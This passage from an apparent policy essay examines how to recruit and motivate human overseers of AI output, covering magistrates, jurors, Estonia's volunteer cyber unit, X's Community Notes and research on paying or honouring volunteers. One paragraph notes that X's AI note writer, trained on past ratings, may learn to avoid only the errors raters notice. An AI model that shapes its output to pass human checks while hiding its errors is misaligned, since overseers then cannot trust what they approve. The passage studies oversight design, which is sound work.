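Recruitment may also be speeding up. Almost 1,500 people became magistrates in the first half of 2026, nearly twice as many as in the same period of 2025, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Thousands step forward in record magistrate recruitment drive*. The government has since launched a £4 million advertising campaign. A survey for the campaign found that only 32 percent of British adults knew that magistrates are volunteers from the local community, so some willing people may never have considered becoming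 one.

Volunteers don't come equally from all parts of society. In *Magistrates* (2026), another parliamentary answer, Sackman said that about 3 percent of magistrates appointed in 2024/25 came from routine or manual occupations. Weber would have expected this, since poorer people have less time for unpaid office. The Magistrates' Association says that the expenses system leaves some volunteers out of pocket, and it has asked for half-day sittings to help people with jobs or children. Selection may also contribute. *Magistrates recruitment* (Gibbs, 2026) describes a recruitment panel member who feared that the process favoured professional, middle-class candidates.

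### Jurors

Jury service is compulsory. In England and Wales, officials choose jurors at random from the electoral register, and courts can fine people up to £1,000 for ignoring a summons. Many jurors may be glad to serve, but their attendance is poor evidence that they are willing.

Compulsory service can fill oversight places even when the work is dull, and random selection brings in people who would never have applied. The staffing example requires 25,000 hours of work a week. A government could supply those hours by summoning 26,000 people a year to check AI work for two weeks each, at 25 hours a week, which would be a light burden for a country with millions of adults.

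The duty would be much heavier if only experts could do the work. If the country had 100,000 of them, each would have to serve about once every four years. Employers would lose staff for two weeks, and some people might avoid qualifying as experts to escape the duty.

Courts don't expect jurors to be experts. The judge explains the law, and when a case depends on DNA evidence or financial accounts, the parties can call expert witnesses. Jurors with no training in genetics can then decide which experts to believe, but they would probably not notice a mistake in the DNA analysis that neither side's expert had pointed out.

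### Estonia's volunteer cyber defenders

Estonia has tried to mobilise people who already have technical skills. In 2007, during a dispute with Russia over a Soviet war memorial, cyberattacks disrupted the websites of Estonian banks, newspapers and government bodies. According to the Estonian Ministry of Defence's *Cyber security*, the Cyber Defence Unit dates from 2011 and brings together volunteer IT specialists to protect the country's digital services. The unit belongs to the Defence League, a volunteer military organisation.

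Members of the unit train together, share knowledge about threats and take part in exercises. The Estonian Defence League says that many live and work abroad and participate online. This remote participation makes the unit a useful model for AI oversight, since a dam engineer living in another country could also review a report online.

It is harder to establish how many specialists duty has attracted. The Estonian Defence League's *General info* puts the whole League's membership at about 18,000, or roughly one in 75 Estonians, but this includes people who train as ordinary soldiers as well as cyber specialists.

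These figures also don't show how many members of the cyber unit have paid jobs in computing. A large majority probably do, because the unit seeks existing specialists, and few people become specialists in computer security without working in it. RAND, a research organisation, describes the unit as a way to build and use digital skills across the public and private sectors. If companies and ministries stopped employing such people, the unit would lose its main source of recruits.

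Members' jobs could also make them unavailable when the country needs them most. A bank's security engineer might gladly help defend a hospital's network, but in a nationwide attack her bank would want her too.

Estonia also trains some specialists itself. The Ministry of Defence describes an 11-week basic course in cyber skills during military service, followed by an 18-week internship. These 29 weeks of free training partly address the worry that juniors will have nowhere to learn, but expertise takes years. The ministry also mentions that conscripts can use the skills in their later careers. The training would be less attractive if those careers disappeared.

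The unit is good evidence that specialists will volunteer for their country when it faces an obvious threat. Checking AI-written benefit decisions is routine work that involves no such threat, so it might appeal to far fewer of them.

### How Community Notes decides what to publish

Volunteers already oversee AI work in large numbers on the social network X. In a system called Community Notes, they write short notes correcting misleading posts and rate one another's notes. X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

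X doesn't ask raters about their politics. An algorithm infers their viewpoints from how they rated earlier notes. In simplified form, it fits this equation to the ratings:

rating = average rating + rater's generosity + note's score + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

A "helpful" rating counts as 1 and a "not helpful" rating as 0. The last term accounts for support that comes mainly from one side, so a note gets a high score only if it also appeals to the other side. X publishes a note only if its score is above 0.4 (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025, *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X*).

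The table gives two invented examples. It assumes an average rating of 0.2, equally generous raters, and viewpoints of +1 on the left and −1 on the right.

| Note | Left-wing raters who find it helpful | Right-wing raters who find it helpful | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A photograph is ten years old | 90 percent | 90 percent | 0.70 | Published |
| A politician's claim is misleading | 100 percent | 10 percent | 0.35 | Not published |

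If 900 of 1,000 raters were on the left, 91 percent of all raters would find the second note helpful, but its score would still be 0.35. So a political faction can't get a note published just by outnumbering its opponents.

### How much the volunteers do

Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues count about 605,000 people a month who write or rate Community Notes, more than twice the number of active editors on English Wikipedia. About 40,000 of them write notes. Between September 2025 and March 2026, volunteers gave about 34 million ratings, according to figures in the R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*. If a rating takes a minute and a half, as the institute assumes, volunteers spent about 29,000 hours a week on ratings, more than the 25,000 in the staffing example.

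But this averages only about three minutes a week per person, and few of the checks in the staffing example would take as little as a minute and a half. The ratings are also concentrated, as usual, with the busiest tenth of raters giving 61.5 percent of them, according to *Two Fault Lines* (2026). *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) reports that the most active raters tend to be the most partisan, and that removing even a tiny number of them can noticeably change which notes X publishes.

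Writers also leave quickly. Only 31 percent of those who wrote their first note in the second half of 2024 were still writing a year later, compared with 40 percent of those who started in the second half of 2023.

Even with so many raters, most notes never get a verdict. Of the notes written since the start of 2024, 9.4 percent were rated "helpful", while 87.1 percent lacked enough ratings or enough agreement for any verdict. R Street Institute found that notes that received a verdict typically waited about six hours for it. That is fast for volunteers, but notes often arrive after a post has spread most rapidly, according to a study of 237,180 posts and their reposts reported in Engadget's *Elon Musk says X will DM you about posts* (2026).

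### When AI writes the notes

In September 2025 X began to accept notes written by AI programs, while human raters continued to decide which notes to publish. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work for the company that runs X, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that the number of notes published per day has since risen by 86 percent. In June 2026 the company's own AI program, the Community Writer, produced 52 percent of published notes but used only 22 percent of the raters' effort.

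Volunteer review of AI-written notes is one of the clearest successes of AI oversight by volunteers. The reviewers can reject the notes and often do, and they now get more corrections out of the same effort. People also still contribute notes of their own. On 30 percent of the posts with a published note, only people had proposed one.

However, the Community Writer learns from past ratings what people are likely to find helpful, and it withdraws poorly rated notes, sometimes after only three ratings. It may therefore learn to avoid only the errors that raters notice, the risk that Bowkis and colleagues described. The volunteers also increasingly depend on a few suppliers. Eight AI contributors wrote 50.3 percent of the visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026, according to Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes*. Miller and colleagues point out that the Community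 Writer has no private access to X's systems and must follow the same rules as its rivals.

Volunteers also seem to avoid the hardest checks. In *The Laziness of the Crowd*, Wack, Warren and Alam (2026) examined about 2,250 posts about vaccines and asked 382 people how difficult the claims looked to check. The harder a claim seemed, the less likely it was to have a published note. The researchers think raters skip notes that would take much effort to evaluate, though they inferred this from the pattern and didn't watch people decide. If they are right, volunteers are least likely to correct the plausible falsehoods that deceive the most people.

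Political agreement can also be a poor guide to accuracy. Renée DiResta, who studies online rumours, built an AI program that writes notes. In *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (Agents of Influence), she says that raters liked its notes on topics such as the causes of body odour but reacted badly when it wrote that ivermectin doesn't cure cancer. The problem extends beyond America. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026) reached the conclusion in their title, *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, after studying 1.9 million notes and opinion data from 13 countries.

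The notes that X does publish can be very good, even on technical subjects. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues cite a study in which medical professionals judged 97 percent of 205 notes about COVID-19 accurate. They add that notes often rely on professional fact-checkers and the news media. An amateur can write an accurate note about a vaccine by citing someone paid to find out the facts, but without that paid work she might have nothing reliable to cite.

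### Judging what is fair and finding what is wrong

Civic duty can therefore recruit large numbers of people to judge what is fair or acceptable. It has a weaker record of giving people technical skills they didn't already have. Magistrates have legal advisers, writers of Community Notes can cite fact-checkers, and Estonia's volunteers mostly seem to have had their skills before they joined.

An optimist could reply that much AI oversight concerns values and so doesn't need specialists. For example, a stricter AI system for screening benefit claims would stop more fraud but also reject more honest claimants. A computer scientist has no special authority to decide how many wrongful rejections are acceptable, and a panel of citizens arguably has a stronger right to make that choice.

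Community Notes gives the reply some support. When raters called an AI-written note unhelpful, their most common reason was that the post didn't need one. R Street Institute found this reason in 50.6 percent of unhelpful ratings of AI notes, compared with 42.4 percent for human ones. Raters were less likely to complain that AI notes were biased or speculative. Deciding whether a post needs a note takes judgement about what other people will find useful, and ordinary users can supply that.

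Lay volunteers could greatly reduce the number of experts a country needs by taking over checks that are purely about values. If half of the 50,000 weekly checks in the staffing example were of this kind, the country would need 500 full-time experts instead of 1,000. The real proportion is unknown and would differ between fields.

But many decisions can't be divided so neatly. The citizens on the benefits panel can weigh fraud against wrongful rejections only if someone has measured how often each occurs, which takes an expert. They could also all agree that an individual decision was fair without realising that the AI system had misread the regulation it applied.

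## What happens when volunteer or civic work is paid

If too few people volunteer to check AI work, a government could pay people to do it. Some psychologists and economists warn that this can backfire, because pay and other external rewards can weaken people's non-market motivation. This effect is called *crowding out*. If it is strong enough, people do less work when paid than they did as volunteers.

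### How pay could put people off

Paying people for work they enjoy could weaken their interest in it. In an experiment published in 1971, Edward Deci had students solve puzzles and paid some of them during one session. After he stopped paying, those students tended to spend less of their free time on the puzzles than before. An overseer who enjoys hunting for errors might likewise come to see it as a job and lose interest if the pay ended.

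Pay could also change how other people see the overseer. Neighbours of a retired engineer who inspects dam reports for free can tell that she cares about dams, but if she gets £50 a report, they can't be sure she isn't doing it for the money. After a few years, she may also start to doubt her own motives.

Finally, pay could change who applies, even if it doesn't change anyone's motives. A higher fee might attract more capable people who have other offers, or people who care about little except the fee.

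The right fix depends on which of these is happening. Letting the engineer give her fee to charity might protect her reputation, but it wouldn't help an organiser tell good applicants from bad ones.

### A model of small and large payments

Bénabou and Tirole (2006), in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*, modelled the effect of pay on reputation. In their model, people contribute to a good cause because they care about it, because they want the money, and because they want to look generous and not greedy. Observers see what a person does and what she is paid for it, but have to guess her motives. In simplified form, the average contribution is:

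contribution = interest in the cause + value of money × payment + concern for reputation × credit

Credit is the amount of generosity that observers infer from each extra bit of contribution:

credit = 1 ÷ (1 + θ² × payment²)

Here θ measures how much people differ in their desire for money, compared with how much they differ in their interest in the cause. Without a payment, credit is 1, because only interest in the cause explains why some people contribute more than others. As the payment rises, observers attribute more of the contribution to money. This version assumes that interest in the cause and desire for money are unrelated, and that nobody minds looking greedy.

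The table uses values from one of Bénabou and Tirole's illustrations: 4 for interest in the cause, 1 for the value of money, 14.6 for concern for reputation and 0.2 for θ. The units are arbitrary.

| Payment | Due to interest | Due to money | Due to reputation | Total contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 14.6 | 18.6 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | 7.3 | 16.3 |
| 10 | 4 | 10 | 2.9 | 16.9 |
| 15 | 4 | 15 | 1.5 | 20.5 |

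A payment of 5 lowers the total because people lose 7.3 units of reputational motivation and gain only 5 from the money. At 15, they have almost no reputational motivation left to lose, and the money more than makes up for the loss. Any payment between about 2 and 12.6 gets the organiser less than no payment would. A payment below 2 raises the total slightly because reputational motivation barely falls at first.

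The result depends on people caring a great deal about their reputation. If that concern were below about 7.7 in this example, every increase in the payment would raise contributions. But if people also dislike looking greedy, and differ much more in greed than in interest in the cause, even a tiny payment can sharply reduce contributions.

The model also predicts that payment will attract people who want money and drive away some who were there for the cause. Bénabou and Tirole mention a 1973 study by William Upton in which payment brought in new donors but reduced blood donations from people who had regularly given for free.

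### The classic evidence

The modern debate began with *The Gift Relationship* (1970), in which the social scientist Richard Titmuss compared blood donation in Britain, where donors were unpaid, and the United States, where many were paid. He argued that payment put off altruistic donors and attracted poorer people who were more likely to carry diseases such as hepatitis. But the two countries differed in many other ways, so the comparison couldn't isolate the effect of payment.

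Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini tested small payments directly, with pairs of Israeli students who collected money for charity door to door. Unpaid pairs collected about 239 shekels on average. Pairs who were promised 1 percent of what they raised, out of the researchers' own funds, collected 154. Those promised 10 percent collected 219, still less than the unpaid pairs. This resembles the middle rows of the table, where paying more helps but doesn't fully make up for the loss caused by introducing payment.

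Generous offers can fail too. In 1993 Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked residents of a Swiss region whether they would accept a nuclear waste site in their town. About 51 percent said yes. When the researchers added that the government would pay each resident several thousand dollars a year, only about 25 percent said yes. The payment may have made accepting the site feel like taking a bribe rather than doing something for their country. Its size may also have made residents doubt that the site was safe. The offer was hypothetical, though, and they might have answered differently if the money had been real.

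In the experiment that best fits Bénabou and Tirole's model, Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson invited 238 people in Sweden to become blood donors. Without payment, 52 percent of women and 28 percent of men agreed. With an offer of about $7, the share fell to 30 percent among women and rose to 37 percent among men, though the rise could easily be due to chance. When people could give the $7 to a cancer charity, 53 percent of women agreed.

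Bénabou and Tirole suggest that women may care more about being seen, and seeing themselves, as compassionate. That would explain both why more of them agreed without pay and why the $7 discouraged them. However, each group had only about 40 people once the 238 participants were divided by sex and offer, so this experiment alone is not enough to establish the pattern.

### What people did when the rewards were real

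Later studies of blood donation found less reason to worry. IZA World of Labor's *Incentives for prosocial activities*, a review from about 2016, reports that T-shirts, gift cards and time off work increased donations in several countries without attracting a larger share of unsuitable donors. After the rewards ended, donations didn't fall below their original level.

The review offers a plausible reason for the disagreement. Most of the negative results came from surveys and laboratory experiments, in which people knew researchers were watching, while the later studies recorded what donors actually did. Someone asked whether she would give blood for money may say no because that seems the respectable answer.

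But those studies don't show that cash would work as well. Most of the rewards were gifts, which donors could take as thanks, and many donors were already used to getting them. The American Red Cross also gave its small rewards to everyone who turned up, whether or not they could donate, so nobody needed to lie about their health to get one. An AI overseer paid only for completed checks, however, has a reason to pretend she has done them properly.

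Some of the extra blood also came from donors who would otherwise have given at other drives. In northern Ohio, donors went to drives that offered rewards instead of neighbouring ones that didn't, or waited until a reward was available. If one hospital started paying volunteers to check its AI system's diagnoses, it might just draw them away from a nearby hospital.

Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, give little support to strong claims that payment helps or harms. In 2013 Claudia Niza, Burcu Tung and Theresa Marteau pooled trials of incentives for blood donation and found no clear effect. In *Financial Incentives and Performance* (2022), Cala, Havranek and colleagues collected 1,568 estimates from 44 economics studies and corrected for publication bias, the tendency of striking results to get published more often than dull ones. After the correction, money had no effect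 or a tiny one in field experiments, including those on prosocial behaviour.

An average effect near zero counts against expecting a bonus to produce much more checking or to drive everyone away. But that average can hide gains among some people and losses among others, as in the Swedish experiment. A bonus for schoolwork or a game is also very different from a fee that lets an expert take a day off her paid job.

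### Paying academic reviewers

Experiments with academic reviewers are much closer to AI oversight, because the reviewers are experts who look for mistakes. Chetty, Saez and Sándor (2014), in *What Policies Increase Prosocial Behavior?*, ran the most informative one at the *Journal of Public Economics*. Over 20 months, they randomly divided about 1,500 reviewers into four groups. One group had the journal's usual deadline of about six weeks, and another had four weeks. A third had four weeks and received a $100 gift card for meeting the deadline. The fourth had the usual deadline, but the journal told these reviewers it would publish their names and how long they took.

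| Terms | Invitations accepted | Median days to review |
|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 67.6 percent | 48 |
| Four weeks | 64.1 percent | 36 |
| Four weeks and $100 | 72.0 percent | 28 |
| Six weeks and published times | 61.1 percent | about 46 |

The $100 made people more willing to review, and faster. Within 28 days, 66 percent of reviewers who agreed to review under this offer had sent in their reports, compared with 36 percent of those who had the same deadline but no reward. The shorter deadline saved more time than the money did, at no cost, and the journal later adopted it for all reviewers.

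Publishing how long reviewers took sped them up slightly but led some people to refuse to review. One reviewer withdrew, saying they would have sent a report on time under a different policy. Publishing the times worked mainly on tenured professors, who responded less to money and deadlines than untenured reviewers did. Chetty and coauthors suspect that untenured reviewers were already worried about what senior colleagues thought of them.

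The experiment also tested directly for crowding out. The journal stopped the payments about six months before the other policies ended. If money had damaged reviewers' motivation, the paid group should then have become slower than the four-week group, which had never been paid. It didn't, and it accepted about as many invitations as that group. Nearly half of the paid group's reviewers hadn't received an invitation while the payments lasted, but excluding those reviewers gave similar results.

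It is harder to tell whether the reviews were as good. Editors followed the reviewers' advice equally often in all four groups, but reports from the paid group and the group with published times were about 100 words, or 11 percent, shorter. Those reviewers may have cut padding or left out something useful, such as a second check of a proof. Reviewers in all four groups behaved alike at 20 other journals from the same publisher, so the $100 doesn't seem to have led paid reviewers to neglect those journals.

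A larger payment had a smaller effect at *Critical Care Medicine*. In *Effect of Monetary Incentives on Peer Review Acceptance and Completion*, Cotton, Alam and colleagues (2025) describe how the journal offered reviewers $250 in alternating two-week periods. Reviewers accepted 53 percent of the paid invitations and 48 percent of the unpaid ones, a difference that could be due to chance. There is better evidence that payment increased the share of invitations that led to a completed review, which was 50 percent with payment and 42 percent without. The typical paid review took 11 days, compared with 12 for an unpaid one, and editors rated the two groups' reviews equally highly.

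Paying reviewers is expensive, even though it did not crowd out reviewing in this trial. In *Monetary Incentives for Peer Review at a Medical Journal*, a conference summary of the trial, Cotton and colleagues estimate that paying every reviewer would cost the journal nearly $150,000 a year. For every 100 invitations, the journal would spend about $12,400 and get between seven and eight extra reviews. Each extra review would cost about $1,640, because the journal would also have to pay the people who would have reviewed for nothing.

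### When the terms change along with the pay

*Biology Open* got much more dramatic results, but it changed more than the fee. It recruits a pool of reviewers who agree to its terms in advance. EASE's *A step towards feasible payments for reviewers?* (2025) describes the 2024 pilot, in which freelance reviewers received £220 per manuscript and others received £600 a quarter for reviewing up to three. Freelancers had one working day to accept or decline, and all reviewers had four working days to deliver. An editor then scored each review 0, 50 or 100. Reviewers who scored 0 were not paid or invited again.

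According to *Biology Open 2024*, the 20 manuscripts in the pilot took an average of 4.6 working days from submission to a first decision, and none took more than seven. *Fast & Fair peer review*, a preprint about the pilot, reports that only two of the journal's ten academic editors took part.

The journal expanded the scheme in 2025. Research Information's *Biology Open paid peer review model cuts times to five working days* reports an average time of 5.5 working days for that year, compared with 37.7 under conventional review. Reviewers in the paid pool accepted 67 percent of invitations and finished 98 percent of the reviews they accepted, compared with 23 and 87 percent under the conventional system. So about 66 of every 100 paid invitations led to a review, compared with 20 of every 100 conventional ones. Editors also gave fewer low scores to the paid reviews.

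The money probably didn't cause most of the improvement. *Critical Care Medicine* offered a similar sum and saved about one day. The people in *Biology Open*'s pool had already said that they wanted to review quickly for a fee, which probably helps explain why they accepted more invitations. The manuscripts differed too. When nobody in the pool had the right expertise, a manuscript went through conventional review (Gorelick 2026, *Biology Open 2025*), so the slower, conventional group included the manuscripts that were hardest to find reviewers for.

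The fee may still have been essential, since few volunteers would be likely to accept a four-day deadline and a grade. An organiser can also withhold pay when a check is late or careless. AI overseers could work on similar terms, graded on whether they catch planted errors. Such a test might well insult volunteers, but paid reviewers could regard it as part of the job.

Payment might also bring in people who can't afford to volunteer. The medical journal *BMJ* asks patients and members of the public to review research, and in November 2024 it announced it would start paying them. Schroter, Harmston and colleagues surveyed these reviewers two weeks later for *Exploring Views on Remuneration for Review*, and 183 of 267 replied. Most (93 percent) said they reviewed mainly to contribute a patient's perspective, but 48 percent said £50 would make them more likely to accept a review, while 33 percent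 said it wouldn't. About half thought offering £50 or a journal subscription would attract a more diverse group.

One in five respondents had concerns about payment. Some worried that reviewers would join for the wrong reasons, and others that they would lose means-tested benefits, which would make the payment least useful to the people who most needed the money. These were survey answers, like those of the Swiss residents, so if people tend to play down their interest in money, the £50 may have a larger effect than respondents said.

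### Allowances and sponsorship

Many organisations already pay their volunteers a little. In Germany, about one volunteer in ten was paid in 2014. Instructors such as sports coaches could earn up to €2,100 a year tax-free until 2013, when the government raised the limit to €2,400 to encourage volunteering. Tassi and Voorintholt (2026), in *The effects of monetary compensation on paid volunteers*, used tax records to test whether the higher limit kept people in their roles longer. They compared volunteers who had been at the old limit, and could now be paid more, with others who earned between €1,000 and €2,000.

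The reform had no significant effect on how long volunteers stayed, what they earned in their regular jobs or how much they gave to charity. If anything, the volunteers who could get a raise became slightly more likely to leave. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the effect on their yearly rate of leaving could be anywhere from a 5 percent decrease to an increase of nearly 30 percent, so the reform probably didn't make them much more likely to stay.

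Tassi and Voorintholt think the volunteers' interest in the work or concern for their self-image may have cancelled out the appeal of the money. A simpler explanation is that €300 a year is only €25 a month, and not everyone at the old limit got it. The study can't show what happens when an organisation starts paying volunteers who used to be unpaid, because everyone in the study already received an allowance.

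Some evidence comes from open-source programmers. In 2019 GitHub began letting users sponsor developers whose work they valued. Annamaria Conti and three colleagues studied about 100,000 GitHub users in *Incentivizing Innovation in Open Source* (2023). Developers who signed up for sponsorship produced more after the scheme began. But those who received money, whatever the amount, then started fewer new projects and did less other work for the community, though they wrote about as much code as before.

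The scheme seems to have increased output overall, but its effect on the type of work is more worrying for oversight. If sponsors mostly reward visible code, a developer may spend less time answering questions or helping others with their projects. She may also have less time for new projects because her sponsors expect her to maintain the old ones, even if her motivation hasn't changed. The extra maintenance might be an improvement for a neglected project that hospitals rely on.

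### Whether higher pay attracts the wrong people

Titmuss worried about who would come forward for money, and the same worry applies to AI overseers. To separate pay's effect on who applies from its effect on how hard people work, researchers can advertise the same job on different terms in different places and compare the applicants.

In 2011, Ernesto Dal Bó, Frederico Finan and Martín Rossi tested how pay affects recruitment when Mexico's government was hiring people to work on development in poor communities. Some recruitment sites advertised 5,000 pesos a month and others 3,750. The higher wage attracted applicants who had higher IQ scores and had been earning more elsewhere, and they were no less interested in public service. People were also more likely to accept the job when it paid more.

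A recruitment drive in Uganda had less encouraging results. Erika Deserranno varied how much people expected to earn in the new role of village health promoter. Higher expected earnings attracted more applicants but fewer of the most public-spirited people, who took the high pay as a sign that the job did less for the community. This was a loss because the public-spirited recruits stayed longer and performed better.

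In Zambia, Nava Ashraf and colleagues varied the advertisements for a new health post without changing the pay. Some emphasised serving the community, and others emphasised career prospects. The career advertisements attracted less public-spirited applicants on average. However, the most able of the extra applicants were just as public-spirited as the others, and they were the ones hired. They did a better job, and child malnutrition in their areas was 25 percent lower.

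Whether higher pay brings in worse people therefore depends partly on how well the employer can screen applicants. The blood banks Titmuss studied couldn't yet detect hepatitis reliably, so they had to rely on donors to be honest. An organiser of AI oversight could give applicants AI output containing known errors and hire those who found them. It would be harder to test whether they would still read carefully, unsupervised, in their fifth year.

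None of the three jobs required expertise that takes a decade to acquire, so these experiments can't show how pay affects how many people learn a field.

### When crowding out is a good reason not to pay overseers

The objection is strongest when an organiser wants to give a token payment to people who already volunteer and are proud of it. Suppose the country in the staffing example offered its 10,000 volunteers £5 an hour. If they reacted like the Swedish women, whose rate of agreeing to donate fell by 42 percent, the hours of checking would fall from 25,000 a week to about 14,400, and the country would pay £72,000 a week for work it used to get free. It would be safer to cover volunteers' expenses or let them pass the fee to a charity. Honours might also avoid the problem, although people can suspect volunteers of seeking recognition too.

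The objection is much weaker when the money pays for additional experts. If the country left its volunteers unpaid and hired 500 more experts for 25 hours a week each, the new experts would supply 12,500 hours a week. The volunteers might resent this and leave, but even if their hours also fell by 42 percent, the country would have about 26,900 hours of checking a week, more than it started with. The total would fall only if the volunteers withdrew more than half of their hours. A field like drainage regulation may have no volunteers to crowd out.

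Crowding out is also a poor reason not to pay people while they learn a field. The experiments mostly tested small payments on people who could already do the task. A salary might make a trainee's motives look less pure, but without one she may never become an expert.

Badly designed pay is a more common danger than crowding out, and people often confuse the two. Overseers who earn a fee for each completed check have a reason to approve work without reading it, and those who earn one for each reported error have a reason to report errors that aren't there, as curl's maintainers found with their bug bounty. In both cases a government would see more careless checking and might conclude that money had destroyed its overseers' sense of duty, when the cause was the way it had set the fees.

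A government that isn't sure whether to pay overseers could pay some of them, chosen at random, and compare them with the rest. A failed trial might do little lasting harm, since the reviewers and blood donors went back to their old habits when the rewards ended. But another well-known study by Gneezy and Rustichini suggests that the harm could last. When Israeli day-care centres began to fine parents who collected their children late, more parents came late, apparently because they now felt that they were paying for the extra time. Parents went on coming late after the centres dropped the fine.

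## Awards, honours and status in place of pay

A government that can't afford to pay its overseers, or fears that a token fee would put volunteers off, could honour them instead. An *award* here means a public honour valued mainly for recognition, not money. It costs the giver little, and nobody can accuse the recipient of doing the work for money.

### Why an award can motivate people

*Fostering Public Good Contributions with Symbolic Awards* (Gallus, 2017) discusses several reasons why an award might keep a volunteer contributing. Other people may think more highly of her. She may come to see herself as generous and try to live up to that, or feel that she belongs to the group that honoured her. An award also shows her that somebody noticed her work among that of thousands of others. But a volunteer who learns from an award that she has done more than most may decide that she has done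 enough.

A committee can give an award without defining good work in advance, which is useful when the work is hard to measure. Gallus adds that awards can create ties of loyalty between giver and recipient. Such loyalty is a drawback for AI oversight, because an expert who has accepted a medal from an AI company may be slower to criticise the company.

People learn little about a recipient from an award that nearly everyone has. The table shows where the average overseer with an award and the average one without would stand if organisers could rank all their overseers and always honoured the best.

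| Share honoured | Average recipient ranks above | Average non-recipient ranks above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 99.5 percent of overseers | 49.5 percent |
| 10 percent | 95 percent | 45 percent |
| 50 percent | 75 percent | 25 percent |
| 90 percent | 55 percent | 5 percent |

An overseer without an award is probably about average if awards are rare, but she looks like one of the worst if nine in ten overseers have one. If people care only about rank, giving more awards can't raise everyone's standing.

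An award also needs an audience. Gallus cites an experiment in which medals for blood donors increased donations only if the donors received them publicly. Strangers can appreciate a blood donation, but only people who understand dams can tell whether an inspector deserves a prize for checking dam reports. If paid work in a field disappears and its experts retire, the audience for its awards shrinks.

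### An award for new Wikipedia editors

Gallus tested a purely symbolic award on German-language Wikipedia between September 2012 and July 2013. Editors there mostly use pseudonyms, so the award was unlikely to help anyone's career.

About 3,000 people a month made their first edit to an article. A program selected the unblocked accounts that had made at least two edits, with at least five days between the first and the last. Gallus then checked the remaining 500 or so individually and removed vandals, advertisers, duplicate accounts and people whose article edits had all been deleted. She randomly chose 150 of the roughly 370 who were left to receive the "Edelweiss with Star". They got a message and a picture on their discussion page, and their pseudonyms were listed on an official page alongside the names of the Wikipedia editors behind the award. Nothing on that page indicated that the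 winners had been chosen at random.

Over eleven rounds, this produced 1,617 recipients and 2,390 similar editors who did not receive the award and probably never heard of it. The table shows the share of each group that made at least one edit in each period.

| Period after the award | Recipients | Others | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 42 percent | 35 percent | 7 points |
| First quarter | 52 percent | 47 percent | 5 points |
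| Second quarter | 34 percent | 31 percent | 3 points |
| Third quarter | 27 percent | 24 percent | 3 points |
| Fourth quarter | 26 percent | 23 percent | 3 points |

By the fifth quarter, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

Scientific American reported that the award raised retention by 20 percent in the first month. This was an increase of seven percentage points, since 42 percent of recipients made an edit that month and 35 percent would have done so without the award. By the fourth quarter, it took about 33 awards to keep one additional editor.

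The later figures are harder to interpret because some recipients won a second or third award, which the committee gave on merit, and other editors may have encouraged people who already had an award. Gallus also warns against relying too much on a single surprising result. She calculates that a reader who had given the hypothesis a 5 percent chance beforehand should now give it about 51 percent. She does not rank the possible explanations, though the popular account emphasised belonging.

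The award encouraged some unglamorous work. In the first month, 19 percent of recipients took part in discussions about articles and other matters, compared with 13 percent of non-recipients, and 8 percent helped with rules and administration, compared with 6 percent of non-recipients.

But the experiment measured whether people stayed active, not whether they became experts. An editor who corrected one comma in a quarter counted as active. If volunteer overseers behaved like these editors, an organiser who wanted 1,000 of them still active in the fourth quarter would have to recruit about 4,300 people who were already experts if there were no awards, or 3,800 with awards.

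### Stars for hairdressers in Zambia

*No margin, no mission?* (Ashraf, Bandiera and Jack, 2014) compared recognition with money. A health organisation in Lusaka trained 771 hairdressers and barbers to explain HIV prevention to their customers and sell female condoms. The researchers randomly assigned neighbourhoods to one of four schemes. One group of stylists worked as volunteers. A second earned 10 percent of the retail price of each pack they sold, and a third earned 90 percent. The fourth got a thermometer-shaped display with a star for each pack sold, and the promise of a certificate at a ceremony for anyone who sold more than 216 packs in a year.

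The volunteers bought an average of about seven packs to restock their salons over the year, and the stylists with stars bought more than twice as many. Neither cash scheme had a detectable effect on average. The effect of the stars lasted all year, even though only one person sold enough to qualify for the ceremony. Still, 53 percent of the stylists with stars never restocked, compared with about 65 percent in the other groups.

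The stars seem to have worked because they made a stylist's own contribution visible. Some salons in the other groups received an identical-looking thermometer that showed average sales in the area, and it had no effect. The stars worked better where more neighbouring salons also had them, which is the opposite of what the ranking example predicts. Stars didn't have to be rare, because the number of them still showed who had done more.

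Demand for the condoms was so low that even the top fifth of sellers in the 90 percent scheme made only 3.5 percent of their annual earnings from them. Money did increase sales among the poorest stylists. The experiment therefore doesn't show that recognition beats pay. VoxEU's article on the experiment, *No margin, no mission?*, says that non-financial rewards can't replace money as the main form of compensation.

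According to J-PAL's *The Role of Incentives in the Distribution of Public Goods in Zambia*, the stars were more than twice as effective for stylists who already cared about the cause as for other stylists. To get stylists trained, the organisation used money rather than recognition. It paid each one 40,000 kwacha (about $8), or 69 percent of the median salon's weekly earnings, to attend a one-day course.

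### When people work to the measure

Programmers' GitHub profiles used to show how many days in a row they had contributed and their longest streak. On 19 May 2016, GitHub removed both counters without warning. *How Gamification Affects Software Developers* (Moldon, Strohmaier and Wachs, 2020) used the records of 433,138 developers to see what changed.

Long streaks became much rarer. Of the streaks that began in early 2016 and lasted at least two weeks, 4.4 percent went on for more than 100 days. A year later, the figure was 2.0 percent. The counters had also apparently led some people to make one small change a day to keep the number growing. In streaks of 60 days or more, the share of days with only one contribution fell from 36 to 32 percent after the change. Before it, such days had been most common towards the end of a streak, when the programmer had the most to lose.

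Other effects were tiny. Among developers with streaks of at least 20 days, the share of contributions made at weekends fell from 24.3 to 24.0 percent. No group of developers kept their counters, so other trends may explain part of the change over the year. Moldon and colleagues didn't assess the code, and a day's only contribution might have been an important repair.

A target can also lead people to stop once they reach it. Some developers joined a public challenge to write code for 100 days in a row, and many of those who reached 100 days stopped before day 105.

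If a country displayed how many AI outputs each overseer had checked, overseers could gain status most easily by quickly approving short, simple ones. The Zambian stylists could not inflate their star counts as easily because they had to buy a pack to earn each star.

### Co-authorship for experts who test AI

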